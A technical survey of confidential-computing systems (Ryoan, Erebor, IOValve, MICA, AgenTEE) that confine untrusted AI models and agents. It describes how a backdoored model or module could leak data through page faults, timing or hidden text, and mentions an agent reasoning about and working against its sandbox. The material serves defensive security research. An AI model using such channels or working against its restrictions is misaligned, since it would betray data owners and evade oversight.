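23andMe's tag protects its trade-secret method of turning genetic data into health features. Alice controls the topology, so she might try to connect Amazon's module directly to herself. Ryoan would not release the result, because it would still have 23andMe's tag. The labels also enforce Lampson's rule of transitivity, because any module that receives Alice's data becomes confined.

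The council could run its document reader and language model as confined modules. Ryoan would then return the summary to the council, which would use a program it trusted to email the summary.

Users can also get a list of the modules that processed each piece of data, which would help if one later turned out to be faulty. Ryoan cannot check that a module did its job correctly, so the council would still have to judge whether the summary was good.

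### Four services and what confinement cost them

Hunt and colleagues built four services, mostly from existing programs, and compared their running times with the same programs on ordinary Linux.

| Service | What the modules do | Test input | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filtering | Scan for spam (DSPAM) and viruses (ClamAV) | 250 emails, 30% with attachments | 48% |
| Health analysis | Predict disease risk with a simple classifier | 20,000 records of 1.4 kilobytes | 419% |
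| Image processing | Detect faces, smiles, horses and adult content (OpenCV) | 12 images | 27% |
| Translation | Translate French into English (Moses) | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |

Ryoan's overhead depends largely on how much work the module does per request. The image modules spent about two seconds on each image, and sandboxing and encryption added 18% to their running time. The health classifier needed only about a millisecond per record, so buffering and padding the data doubled its time, and resetting its memory added another 55%. Even after a fivefold slowdown, a record would take only a few milliseconds, so an individual user would not notice, though the extra processing time would matter to a provider serving millions of people.

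These figures are partly estimates. Ryoan relies on instructions from the second version of SGX, which was not yet on sale, so the researchers measured what they could on a laptop with the first version and inserted delays to represent the rest. If the new instructions had taken ten times as long as estimated, the email service would have taken a further 25% longer and the translator 4%. Ryoan also requires ClamAV to stay in protected memory throughout, but the laptop had only 128 megabytes of it, and ClamAV filled 404 megabytes after loading its database.

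### The channels Ryoan leaves open

Ryoan's rules cover the channels that software creates. Hunt and colleagues exclude hardware channels, but acknowledge that each one undermines Ryoan's goal.

The most troublesome leak involves page faults. The operating system manages an enclave's memory in four-kilobyte blocks called pages, and can observe which pages the enclave uses. Earlier researchers had used such observations to reconstruct words from documents, as well as images. A malicious module could leak data deliberately by using one page to signal a 0 and another to signal a 1, which would reveal the 20 predictions in 20 steps. Ryoan's way of resetting memory causes extra page faults. Copying all the module's memory back each time would avoid them but take longer.

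Other hardware channels use the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor core share. Attackers have extracted encryption keys from a neighbouring virtual machine by timing their own access to the cache. Someone with physical access could also watch which memory addresses the processor requests, even though the data is encrypted. The operator may be able to read the processor's performance counters, which a module could deliberately raise or lower.

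Ryoan also doesn't prevent leaks through running time, except by limiting them to one signal per request. Hunt and colleagues describe how a sandbox could make every run last a fixed time, but they did not build one. The worst case for Ryoan is a module provider that also runs the machine, since it could program the module to send signals through the hardware and program the operating system to record them. Ryoan closes the easiest channels against such a provider but leaves some fast ones open. Hunt and colleagues thought hardware makers would have to fix these, and hoped the prototype would show why fixing them mattered.

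### Language models and agents as modules

Several of Ryoan's restrictions fit badly with today's AI components. A provider has to recompile its program for Native Client, with all its libraries built in. Ryoan's ban on generating code also rules out just-in-time compilers, which turn parts of a program into machine code while it runs. Native Client can support these compilers, but Ryoan's prototype omits that support to save memory.

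Machine-learning software often generates code in this way. Hunt, Song and colleagues ran into the problem in *Chiron* (2018), which extends Ryoan to model training. Chiron uses Theano, a framework that generates C code for each mathematical operation and compiles it. Theano and the compiler run inside the enclave but outside the sandbox, which confines only the provider's secret code for designing the model. This works because Theano and the compiler are public programs that people can inspect, but the user has to trust both.

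A Native Client module is also limited to four gigabytes of address space, which a seven-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards, would fill or exceed. SGX enclaves run on the main processor, whereas most large models run on graphics processors.

Under the process-once rule, a chatbot could not retain a conversation between messages, so the user would have to resend all of it each time. Agents are harder to support because an agent typically calls a tool, reads the result and then decides what to do next, and a topology without loops cannot return the result to the same module. A builder could chain several copies of the model to allow a fixed number of rounds, but the agent still could not use tools on the open internet.

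With fixed-size output, a model would also have to pad every answer to the maximum length and could not stream it word by word. The rule hides the answer's length from the operator but does not limit what information a permitted answer can carry in its text.

### Native Client, SGX and the successors to Ryoan

Native Client is now obsolete. Google deprecated it in 2017, and Chrome was due to drop it for extensions everywhere except ChromeOS in September 2023 (Dunk, *PSA*, 2023). ChromeOS 138 was the last version to include it, according to Google's *Native Client* page. Google recommends WebAssembly instead, a portable format for compiled programs that also confines each program to its own memory. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) describes TWINE, which runs WebAssembly programs inside an SGX enclave, much as Ryoan ran Native Client.

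HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022) reported that Intel had dropped SGX from its 12th-generation desktop and laptop processors but kept it in server chips, so a later laptop of the kind Hunt and colleagues used would not have it. Intel (2026) still lists SGX for isolating applications, alongside TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) dates the general shift from enclaves to confidential virtual machines to about 2019. Confidential virtual machines are much easier to use because they can run an ordinary operating system and unmodified applications. However, their protection depends on everything inside the virtual machine being trustworthy, so a provider that controls the software inside can read its customers' data.

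*Erebor*, by Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025), applies Ryoan's rules in confidential virtual machines, without Native Client or SGX. A small monitor inside the virtual machine's kernel controls memory settings and every exit from a sandbox. Once a client's data arrives, the monitor kills any sandbox that makes an ordinary system call. It also pads the output to a fixed length. It clears the memory at the end of each client's session, so a conversation could continue within a session.

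Zhang and colleagues ran a language model of about five gigabytes in Erebor using llama.cpp, changing only a few dozen lines of its code. The model took about 13% longer to run than in an ordinary confidential virtual machine. Sandboxes can share one read-only copy of the model, which reduced the memory needed for eight of them from about 36 gigabytes to about 8. Erebor does not support graphics processors. It also assumes that one provider handles the whole request, so it has no counterpart to Ryoan's labels, which let 23andMe and Amazon cooperate. It leaves timing and cache channels out of scope.

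Thijsman and colleagues address Ryoan's restriction to one user's data at a time. Their design lets several organisations compute on combined data over a long period, using WebAssembly inside a confidential virtual machine protected by AMD's technology. The machine's attestation covers a manifest that lists the permitted connections and outputs, and that nobody can change while the machine runs. The design added almost no running time to some programs and about doubled it for others, depending on how they used memory.

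*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) moved the enforcement off the processor. Like MICA, it constrains an untrusted program's channels from outside and does not depend on checking the program's code. A separate programmable network device handles all the program's traffic and sends only encrypted messages in a regular pattern, so the program cannot signal through their size or timing. The device shares no hardware with the program, so the program also cannot interfere with it through a common cache. Lee and colleagues used IOValve to fine-tune language models and run them on large batches of data, and found only a marginal effect on performance.

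## MICA: declaring and attesting the channels between confidential virtual machines

Ryoan and IOValve both protect data by controlling what an untrusted program can reach, without requiring anyone to audit the program. Ghosn and Kogias (2025) generalize this idea in *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB*, arguing that the amount of code inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) matters less than the interfaces through which that code can interact with anything outside.

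### Does the size of trusted code matter?

Ghosn and Kogias think a small TCB rarely achieves its purpose of making code easier to audit or prove correct. In the recent research they reviewed, nobody had verified both the application and all its supporting software inside a TEE. An auditor has to read a program's libraries and the libraries those depend on, all of which keep changing. A confidential virtual machine typically contains a whole Linux system as well, so people who deploy one have mostly stopped trying to keep the code small.

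Because the hardware keeps outsiders away from a TEE's memory, any attack on its secrets must involve some interaction between code inside and outside, such as a hypervisor call, an interrupt, a virtual network card or shared memory. A mathematics library inside a model server poses no risk, however long it is, if it cannot use any of these. Ghosn and Kogias conclude that developers should split their software into modules and state what each module cannot do. They sketch two ways to enforce these limits. One puts a trusted component at the highest privilege level to mediate everything. The other gives the network and storage to separate trusted modules, which untrusted modules can reach only through attested channels.

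The argument can be tested against an attack on SGX enclaves. An operating system sends a program a signal to report an event, such as a division by zero. In *SIGY*, Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues (2024) showed that a hostile operating system can send an enclave false signals. Their simplest example is a program that keeps a running average and restores the old value whenever the arithmetic fails. The attacker sends a false arithmetic error each time a number arrives, so the average stays at zero.

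They examined 14 frameworks for running programs in enclaves. The five with no signal interface were safe. Five of the seven whose code showed such an interface were vulnerable, as were both closed-source frameworks. Intel's own development kit was one of the two safe frameworks with an interface, but it was safe only on the second version of SGX, where the hardware records why the enclave stopped and the kit checks that record. Open Enclave makes the same check, but it also had a second interface for signals between threads, and it was vulnerable.

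These results fit the argument quite well, although Sridhara and colleagues did not compare the frameworks by size. The argument may also need qualifying, because a short, correct check made a dangerous interface safe.

The argument is weaker for the code that enforces the boundaries. Intel's TDX relies on a trusted software module to manage the confidential virtual machines. In version 1.5 Intel added features such as live migration, which moves a running machine to another computer, and the module grew by 34,862 lines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on these changes and reports five vulnerabilities. One let the hypervisor fully compromise a confidential virtual machine, and the other four could leak the module's confidential memory. Intel has since fixed all five.

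The new features added both interfaces and code, so the review cannot separate the effects of the two. But every tenant on the machine depends on that module, and nobody can make it harmless by isolating it, because its job requires interacting with the outside. Its size therefore matters, as it does for any code that other, correct code has not already confined.

### What ordinary attestation leaves out

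Al Sadi and colleagues applied the idea in MICA, which lets the owners of several confidential virtual machines declare the channels between them. The firmware enforces and attests the declaration. MICA runs on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Arm calls its confidential virtual machines Realms.

CCA divides a machine's memory into "worlds". The cloud company's hypervisor runs in the Normal world, and Realms run in the Realm world. A table records which world owns each four-kilobyte block, and the processor checks it at every access, which blocks the hypervisor from reading a Realm's memory. The hypervisor still controls how much memory and processor time each Realm gets. Trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) checks the hypervisor's requests and keeps the Realms apart from one another.

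According to *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025), a Realm's attestation token contains a hash of its configuration and initial memory contents, along with other claims about the Realm and the platform. The token does not list what the Realm can communicate with. The hypervisor can share ordinary memory with a Realm after it starts without changing this hash.

A model that passed attestation could therefore still copy the council's bids into memory it shares with the cloud company. The usual defence is to trust the Realm's code not to do this, which is hard to justify when that code includes a closed-source model server and an operating system.

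### Four earlier designs

Al Sadi and colleagues compare MICA with four other ways to protect such a workflow, using the example of a user who talks to a language model through an agent. Different companies supply the agent and the model, and each keeps its code secret. The user trusts the agent's supplier but not the model's, the two suppliers distrust each other, and none of them trusts the cloud company.

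The simplest design puts the agent and the model in separate confidential virtual machines. Each side must trust all the software in the other's machine, including the operating system, because any of it could pass the data to the host. The two machines must also encrypt everything they exchange, because it travels through memory the hypervisor can read.

Adding a sandbox inside each machine, such as Ryoan's, removes most of the application code from the TCB. The sandboxes and operating systems remain in it, and different companies may maintain them. The messages still need encryption.

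A third design puts both programs in one confidential virtual machine, each in its own sandbox. They can then exchange data quickly through memory the hypervisor cannot read. But everyone has to trust whoever supplies the shared operating system and sandbox, and the suppliers can no longer update their parts independently.

The fourth design adds a monitor at the highest privilege level inside the machine, much as Erebor does. The monitor separates the programs from one another and from the host, so nobody has to trust the operating system. The hardware often allows only a few compartments (TDX allows three besides the monitor's own). Existing monitors also enforce fixed rules written for one trust model, and each compartment needs a second round of attestation.

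| Design | Cost of exchanging data | Code that everyone must trust, besides the TEE | Who faces the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate machines | High | Every operating system and application | Every machine, fully |
| Separate machines with sandboxes | High | Every operating system and sandbox | Every machine, fully |
| One machine, many sandboxes | Low | One operating system and sandbox | One machine, fully |
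| One machine with a monitor | Low | The monitor | The monitor |
| MICA | Low | Whatever the policies leave able to leak | Each machine, as its policy allows |

The last row needs some care because Al Sadi and colleagues list only the TEE as MICA's trusted base in their comparison, but they also treat as trusted any component that can both read and leak confidential data. In practice, these components are the gateways, so a workflow with a badly written gateway is no safer under MICA than under the other designs.

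MICA also requires all components to run on one physical computer, because they communicate through its memory. *Enforcing Attestable Workflows across Untrusted Networks* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) addresses workflows that span several machines.

### What MICA assumes

The client and the suppliers have to trust the hardware and its firmware. The client also trusts each component to do its advertised job, but not to keep data confidential. MICA therefore does not protect against wrong answers. If a bidder's hidden instruction caused the council's model to praise a bad bid, the policy would still allow the summary to reach its destination.

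Denial of service is out of scope, since the cloud company can always turn the machine off. Side channels in the processor's hardware are also out of scope. Covert channels are in scope, but Al Sadi and colleagues promise only to mitigate the known ones as far as they can.

MICA also needs firmware that its designers can extend without changing the hardware, that observes every transition between a TEE and the host, and that lets two TEEs share memory the host cannot read. CCA provides the first two, but it did not originally provide the third because the RMM did not allow one protected block to be mapped into two Realms. The processor separates Realms from the hypervisor, but only firmware checks separate one Realm from another, so Abdollahi and colleagues could lift the restriction by changing firmware alone. Two Realms exchanging data through shared memory used up to 209 times fewer processor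 cycles than two Realms that encrypted everything they exchanged. Sharing one copy of a language model between two Realms also cut the system's memory use by 17% to 44%.

In CAEC, Realms start the sharing, and a shared region is set up and opened to them in one step. MICA separates setup from access, so the host can set up a shared region in advance, but the RMM doesn't give a Realm access to it until that Realm has supplied an acceptable policy.

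Both systems belong to C3Infer, a project led by Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi at Imperial College London. Kogias is an author of CAEC, MICA and the paper on interfaces. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, C3Infer was one of 20 projects that won seed grants of up to £200,000, from more than 300 applications. According to its project page, *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, C3Infer aims to provide confidentiality by restricting and attesting how components communicate, as well as by keeping the TCB small. The project has published its code.

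### The policy, field by field

A MICA policy has a list of peers and a list of channels. The peers are the Realm that supplies the policy, identified by the keyword "Self", and the other Realms in the workflow. Each peer has a short local name and, optionally, a hash of its initial attestation report, which specifies the code that must be running there. Setting a peer's *is_gateway* property to true allows it to use memory that the host can read. Setting its *strict* property to true limits it to the channels listed in the policy.

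A memory channel is a region of shared memory with a size and a type. The host can read a region of type "unprotected" but not one of type "protected". The policy's *mappings* for the channel list each peer that may use the region and the maximum access that peer may have (read, write or execute). The policy can also fix the address at which the region must appear. Access rights determine a channel's direction. If the reader may only write to a region and the model may only read from it, text can pass from the reader to the model, but nothing can return through that channel.

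A mapping may also name "any" in place of a peer, which admits Realms that the policy does not list. This suits a shared service, such as a network gateway whose clients are not known in advance. A counter sets how many Realms may join, and a negative number removes the limit. Every Realm that joins this way reaches the same region, so a careful owner would set the counter to one and give each client its own region.

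In Al Sadi and colleagues' sample policy, one peer writes to a protected region, a second peer reads from it, and an "any" entry with no limit gives everyone else read and write access. The sample is there to show the syntax, but in a real workflow the "any" entry would let the cloud company start its own Realm, attach it to the region and read whatever passed through.

The remaining channels are control-flow channels, which cover the moments when a Realm hands control to the host. This happens when the Realm makes an explicit call or raises an exception, for example by touching a page of memory that the host has not yet supplied. Either event reveals information to the host, and a component could use it to signal, as Ryoan's modules could with system calls. Each entry names the peer it applies to, the type of event (call or exception) and a range of event numbers, and sets one of three responses.

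- **Allow** lets the event through with all the information that normally goes with it.
- **Scrub** lets control pass to the host but first obscures the accompanying information.
- **Block** stops the event. MICA does this by default to any event the policy does not mention.

MICA can force certain timer events through as "scrub" even if the policy would block them, because otherwise a Realm that never gave up control could occupy a processor core forever.

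Even with scrubbing, the host can see that an event happened and when. A Realm that raised an event in some milliseconds and not in others could send the host up to 1,000 bits a second, enough to reveal the 20 disease predictions in the Ryoan example in 20 milliseconds. Al Sadi and colleagues suggest that the firmware could monitor the rate of events and add noise to their timing, which would slow the leak but not stop it.

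### A policy for two components

Suppose the council writes its own gateway program, which receives the encrypted bids, decrypts them, extracts the text, and later sends out the summary. A supplier provides the language model. Written from the gateway's side, and simplified from MICA's format, the policy could look like this:

```
Self = GATEWAY

Peers
  GATEWAY   is_gateway: true    strict: true
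  MODEL     is_gateway: false   strict: true    hash: (the expected model Realm)

Memory channels
  BIDS      protected     64 MB    GATEWAY: write    MODEL: read
  SUMMARY   protected      1 MB    GATEWAY: read     MODEL: write
  NETWORK   unprotected    1 MB    GATEWAY: read and write

Transitions to the host
  GATEWAY   call, number 0         allow
  MODEL     exception, number 1    scrub
```

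The model can read the bids and can write only a summary, which goes back to the council's program. It has no network card or disk and shares no memory with the host. Even if the model contains a backdoor, the bids cannot leave through any memory except the summary region, so the council does not need to know how the model works to rely on this limit. The remaining risks are the one scrubbed exception, the gateway and the wording of the summary.

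The gateway's policy contains the model's hash, and the model's policy may contain the gateway's hash. If each hash also covered the policy inside its Realm, computing either one would require the other. MICA avoids this circular dependency by measuring policies separately from the Realm's starting state. One author can write a single policy for the whole workflow and give every Realm a copy, changing only the "Self" line.

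### From boot to a frozen policy

A Realm that has not yet supplied a policy runs as it would on any CCA machine. It can start with the hypervisor's help and receive confidential data, such as model weights, from its supplier. It cannot access the protected channels, which the RMM keeps closed even though the host has marked them as shared. A Ryoan module has similar freedom until its first input arrives. A hostile Realm could keep this freedom by never supplying a policy, but it would then never receive anyone's data through a protected channel.

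At this stage, the Realm should also ask the host for all the memory it will need. Later requests would raise exceptions, and the Realm's policy may block them.

When the Realm uploads its policy, the RMM stops the host from changing the Realm's memory. It then removes the Realm's access to all unprotected memory that the policy does not declare. If the model's supplier had included a network driver, the Realm would lose access to the driver's shared memory. Next, the RMM matches the protected regions that the host has marked as shared with the protected channels in the policy, one to one, and compares their sizes. It also checks that no block of memory appears twice in the same Realm, because the Realm could otherwise hold a region as read-only at one address and writable at another.

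Next the RMM checks whether the peers' policies agree. It treats the workflow as a graph, with Realms as the nodes and memory channels as the connections. It puts the new Realm's channels in a queue and works through them. For each channel, it identifies the Realm that a local name such as MODEL refers to, either by comparing the hash, if there is one, or by looking up which Realms share the underlying memory and have already uploaded a policy. Then it checks that the two policies have compatible access rights, sizes and types, and that the peer has the properties the new policy requires. If they agree, the RMM adds the peer's channels to the queue and continues until it has visited every channel it can reach.

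If this succeeds, the RMM opens the new Realm's channels with the rights in its policy. If a policy conflicts with another, or the RMM cannot determine which Realm a name refers to, the RMM terminates the uploading Realm.

In the council's workflow the model might upload first. It would then wait, because its channels stay inactive until they have another approved user. When the gateway uploads, the RMM follows the two protected channels to the model and compares the policies. Suppose the supplier had quietly declared an unprotected region for usage statistics. The gateway's policy states that the model is not a gateway, so the check would fail and the RMM would terminate the gateway, since it was the one uploading. The model would keep running but would have received nothing, and the failure would warn the council that something in the workflow did not match its declaration.

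A Realm cannot change its policy once it has been accepted, and MICA does not validate it again. This prevents a component from opening a new channel after it receives data, but a Realm that needs different channels would have to start again. Later Realms must have policies compatible with those already in force.

### Limiting what a peer may pass on

A Realm that controlled only its own connections could protect its data only until the data reached the first recipient. The council's gateway could restrict its own channels perfectly and still lose control of the bids once the model had them. MICA lets one Realm's policy set conditions on another's, which enforces something close to Lampson's rule of transitivity. The two properties of a peer combine in four ways.

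| Condition A's policy sets for peer B | What B can do with A's data |
|---|---|
| Not a gateway, strict | Pass it along the listed protected channels only |
| Not a gateway, not strict | Pass it to Realms that A has never heard of, which may be gateways |
| Gateway, strict | Pass it to the host or along other listed channels, so A must trust B |
| Gateway, not strict | Pass it anywhere |

Only the first row confines B without requiring A to trust it. Setting *is_gateway* to false is not enough, because a model that cannot reach the host could still write the bids to a second Realm, which could send them to the internet. A strict peer cannot have such a hidden partner, because A's policy must list all of that peer's channels and partners. If A also declares those partners strict, the same requirement applies to their partners, and so on through the workflow.

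The memory channels form a graph whose nodes are Realms, with an arrow from each Realm that may write to a region to each Realm that may read it. If only gateways have an arrow to the host, every path from the bids to the host passes through a gateway. For memory channels, the council then needs to check only the gateways' code. Owners who care less about confidentiality can set *strict* to false to avoid keeping track of their peers' connections.

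Ryoan reaches a similar result with labels that travel with the data, so it can distinguish Alice's data from 23andMe's. MICA does not track data. If a gateway receives secrets from two clients, nothing in the policy stops it from sending one client's secret to the other. The policy also has no field for what a Realm retains, so a model that served two clients through the same gateway could pass one client's data to the other. Ryoan's resets prevent this, but under MICA the workflow's owner would need a fresh Realm for each client or a gateway that could detect the leak.

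### Attesting the whole group

Realms connected by active channels, directly or through other Realms, form a group. The RMM can produce one signed report that covers the whole group and records the policies and the state of the channels. It finds the group's members by following the active channels through its own table of which Realms share which memory. A Realm requests the report with one call and collects it with another, since the report can be long.

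With the group report, the council can compare the entire arrangement with the one it intended, and release the key to the bids only if they match. Separate reports could show that a genuine gateway and a genuine model were both running, but not that this gateway shared memory with that model, or that neither shared it with anyone else. Suppliers who care only about their own Realm can still use Arm's ordinary attestation, which MICA leaves unchanged.

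The council still has to know which channels it intended to allow. If its policy mistakenly contained an unlimited "any" entry, the RMM would enforce the policy and sign a report of it. The tests of the film prototype had the same weakness.

*Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (Ghosn, Castes and colleagues, 2025) describes Tyche, a related system for ordinary processors. Its monitor, a small program that controls all of a machine's resources, records and attests which parts of memory belong exclusively to one compartment and which are shared. Any compartment can create smaller ones inside itself. In the paper's example, a user's virtual machine creates a compartment for a company's language model. The company checks in the attestation that the model has exclusive memory before supplying the weights, and the user checks that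 the model can communicate only with the user's virtual machine. Running the model this way slowed it by about 2%.

Tyche is designed for one compartment to create another, whereas MICA's Realms can start independently and come from different owners. Tyche needs no special security hardware, which makes it easier to adopt, but it does not currently protect memory from someone with physical access to the machine.

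### What the Alloy model checks, and the firmware beneath it

Al Sadi and colleagues also modelled MICA in Alloy, a language for describing a design as a set of objects and rules. The modeller states a property that should always hold, such as that no Realm can use a channel its policy does not declare. Alloy then searches for an arrangement of objects that obeys the rules but breaks the property, and displays any it finds. This is useful for a design like MICA's, where the danger lies in unexpected combinations of policies that each look reasonable.

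Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one. Alloy's makers call it a "refuter" rather than a "prover", and accept that a property may be false even when the search finds no counterexample, though a large enough search makes this very unlikely. Alloy limits the size of every search, by default to three objects of each main type, so a default search would miss a flaw that appeared only in a chain of four Realms.

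An Alloy model also describes only the design, not the C code that implements it, so a programming error in the RMM could break a rule that holds in the model. The model also cannot reveal covert channels that it omits.

Other researchers have checked the RMM's code directly, though without MICA's additions. Arm's engineers turn the RMM's specification into test programs and run them through CBMC, a tool that searches a program's possible states for violations, up to a fixed limit. They have fixed several errors found this way. In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran ESBMC, a tool of the same type, on eight of the RMM's commands. It reported 23 violations that CBMC had missed, 16 of them in the command that destroys a Realm. By publication, they had confirmed only one real error, in that same command, and Arm already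 had a fix awaiting review. Checking the others was slow because each violation came with a trace of hundreds or thousands of program states.

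## MICA in use: four AI pipelines, their costs, and hardware attacks

Chips that support Arm's CCA are not yet widely available, so Al Sadi and colleagues evaluated MICA on two prototypes. One runs in QEMU, which emulates a whole computer in software, and they built four pipelines on it to show what MICA's policies can express. The other runs on OpenCCA, which approximates the speed of CCA on a small development board. All the timings come from the OpenCCA prototype, and none covers a whole pipeline.

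The QEMU machine could use at most 3 gigabytes of memory, shared by all the Realms. This limited the number and size of the Realms, so any language model in them had to be tiny by current standards. The researchers also sometimes had to keep data on virtual disks when it would have stayed in memory on real hardware.

### Agents behind a gateway

The first pipeline has two Realms. One runs an agent built with LangChain, a common toolkit for writing agents, and the other runs a network gateway. To reach the internet, the agent writes a request into memory that the two Realms share. The gateway checks the destination against its rules, makes the connection if they permit it, and returns the answer through shared memory. The agent's Realm has no network card and shares no memory with the host, so a request that the gateway refuses has no other way out. The gateway admits agents through MICA's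 "any" entry, so its owner has to limit how many Realms may join.

This arrangement suits agents because start-up attestation reveals little about them. An agent may write and run new code while it works, so a hash of its starting code does not show what it will do later. The gateway's code is short and rarely changes, and a client can check it. MICA freezes the connections between Realms but does not control the egress allowlist, which sets the addresses the agent may contact. The gateway's owner can still update that list, so a client who wants assurance about it has to examine how the gateway loads its rules.

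Ryoan and Erebor would put the restrictions inside the agent's own machine. Al Sadi and colleagues object that the builder would then have to adapt the agent to the sandbox, and that an agent able to observe its restrictions might reason about them and work against them. MICA enforces its restrictions in firmware outside the Realm. An agent could still discover a restriction when a request fails, but it could not reach the code that enforces it.

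The second pipeline adds a Realm that runs a model with llama.cpp, which Erebor also used. The agent exchanges text with the model through one shared region and with the gateway through another. The model's supplier can keep the weights secret from the agent's owner. The owner also gets a model that stays the same, whereas a company selling access over the internet may change its model without notice. The model cannot contact the gateway directly, but the agent can pass on anything it receives from the model.

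### A guardrail the model cannot skip

The third pipeline puts a guardrail between the agent and the model to check prompts and answers against safety or formatting rules. With four Realms and the outside world, there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible one-way connections, and the policies permit eight.

| From | To model | To guardrail | To agent | To gateway | To outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | blocked | blocked | blocked | declared | – |
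| Model | – | declared | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Guardrail | declared | – | declared | blocked | blocked |
| Agent | blocked | declared | – | declared | blocked |
| Gateway | blocked | blocked | declared | – | declared |

If the model contains a backdoor, it can read every prompt that the guardrail forwards and write any reply. Whatever its code does, it cannot pass a prompt to the host or the gateway through shared memory, or give the agent an answer that has not gone through the guardrail.

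The model could still give a false answer, or write one that tells the agent to include a client's name in its next web search. The name would leak only if the guardrail let the answer through, the agent followed the instruction and the gateway permitted the destination. Even if the model cannot avoid the guardrail, a guardrail that is itself a model might not catch the instruction.

A compromised agent has more freedom. Al Sadi and colleagues describe the guardrail as checking prompts and model outputs before anything leaves the workflow, but it checks only what passes between the agent and the model. An agent that holds private documents could send them directly to the gateway, where only the gateway's own rules would apply. Checking outgoing text would require a second guardrail between the agent and the gateway, or a content check in the gateway.

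### Video that moves one way

The fourth pipeline moderates video. The gateway decrypts the incoming file. An encoder then processes the video with ffmpeg, a standard video tool, and a moderation component checks it for nudity with the image classifier NudeNet. The gateway encrypts the result and stores it. All the programs run unmodified, whereas Ryoan would have required their suppliers to recompile them.

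The policies permit five of the twelve possible connections:

- outside to gateway
- gateway to encoder
- encoder to moderator
- moderator to gateway
- gateway to outside

A compromised encoder can read the whole video unencrypted. It can write only to the moderator, so it cannot copy the video to the host or the network, or send anything back to the gateway. However, it can write any data to the moderator. It could alter frames so that the classifier misses content it was meant to detect, or hide data in the picture.

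Data that the encoder hides in a video does no harm if the finished video returns only to its owner. If the owner publishes the video, anyone who knows how the data was hidden can extract it. The encoder could also store one client's footage and hide it in the next client's video, because MICA, unlike Ryoan, does not reset a Realm between clients.

Al Sadi and colleagues derive the limits on the encoder from the policies. They report no experiment with a planted hostile encoder. Miller and colleagues tried all 84 requests in the film workflow. A similar trial here would involve only seven blocked connections and would also test the firmware's code, which the Alloy model does not cover.

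### What MICA costs

Al Sadi and colleagues measured the timings on a Radxa Rock 5B, a single-board computer with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Each Realm had 512 megabytes, and each shared region had 256 kilobytes. The results are averages of ten runs.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting a Realm | 2–4% longer than without MICA |
| Uploading and checking a policy | about 1.5 seconds |
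| Attesting a group of two Realms | 246 milliseconds |
| Attesting a group of three Realms | 598 milliseconds |
| Setting up protected shared memory | about 0.06 seconds per page, against 0.012 for memory the host can read |
| Delivering a message | 2.5 to 14.5 times lower latency than encrypted exchange |
| Code added to the RMM firmware | 3,723 lines, or 7% |

Most of this overhead occurs once, before any secret enters the workflow, so a delay of one or two seconds would hardly matter to a service that runs for hours.

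The setup time per page could matter more. A 256-kilobyte region has 64 pages and would take about four seconds to set up. At the same rate, the 64-megabyte region for bids in the council's policy, which has 16,384 pages, would take over sixteen minutes. A builder could avoid this by sending large files in pieces through a small region, as the researchers did in their message test.

Attestation time rises quickly with the number of Realms in the group. A report on two Realms took about a third longer than Arm's ordinary report on one, and a report on three took about three times as long. The prototype searches its whole table of shared memory for each report, and the search time grows with the square of the number of entries. Al Sadi and colleagues plan a faster search. They did not measure a group of four, the size of the guardrail pipeline.

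The message test compared MICA with two methods that encrypt data and pass it through memory the host can read. The slower method includes PBKDF2, a deliberately slow way of deriving keys, so the 14.5-fold figure probably overstates MICA's advantage. MICA's speed comes from the protected shared memory that CAEC introduced. MICA checks a channel's policy once and adds no work to each message.

In the test, the receiver acknowledged each message, which required a path back to the sender. An acknowledgement can carry information, for example in its timing, so a strictly one-way pipeline would need another way to keep the encoder from sending messages faster than the moderator can process them.

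Al Sadi and colleagues estimate that adding 7% to the firmware reduces the application code that clients must trust by a factor of two to three, because only the gateways remain trusted. But every tenant on the machine depends on the RMM, so an error in the added code would affect more people than an error in one gateway.

### AgenTEE: separate Realms on a personal device

Several of the same researchers applied the idea to phones and other personal devices. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent program, the model and third-party applications in separate Realms on the user's device. The parts come from different companies, and the applications might handle banking or travel bookings.

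AgenTEE mainly protects the companies that supply the agent's components. The user trusts the device, and an ordinary app outside the Realms collects the user's requests and passes them to the agent. The suppliers do not trust the device's operating system or one another, because either might take their model weights, their application's access keys, or their system prompt (the hidden instructions an agent gives a model).

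Each Realm starts from a public software image, opens an encrypted connection to its supplier, and sends an attestation token that shows what is running. If the supplier accepts the token, it sends its private material, such as the weights or the agent's code. The Realms then check one another's attestation and set up shared memory through CAEC.

MICA's policies would narrow two gaps in this arrangement. First, a supplier's private code arrives after the start-up measurement, so a neighbouring Realm that checks the measurement can verify the public image but not the code the supplier added. Second, the agent must send its system prompt to the model, whose Realm has a network connection to its supplier. AgenTEE has no policy that closes this connection, so a dishonest model supplier could collect the prompts. Under MICA, the agent's policy could refuse a model Realm that kept any channel to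 the host.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a travel planner, each with two small models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 1B. They used the same type of board as the MICA tests, again because no commercial CCA hardware existed. They compared AgenTEE with two ordinary processes, whose security depends on the operating system, and two ordinary virtual machines, whose security depends on the hypervisor. The table gives the median time per query, in seconds, over nine queries.

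| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | Added time against processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 | 93.45 | 96.29 | 98.25 | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama | 277.80 | 284.90 | 289.55 | 4.2% |
| Planner, GPT-2 | 163.82 | 168.99 | 170.77 | 4.2% |
| Planner, Llama | 462.31 | 473.26 | 485.18 | 4.9% |

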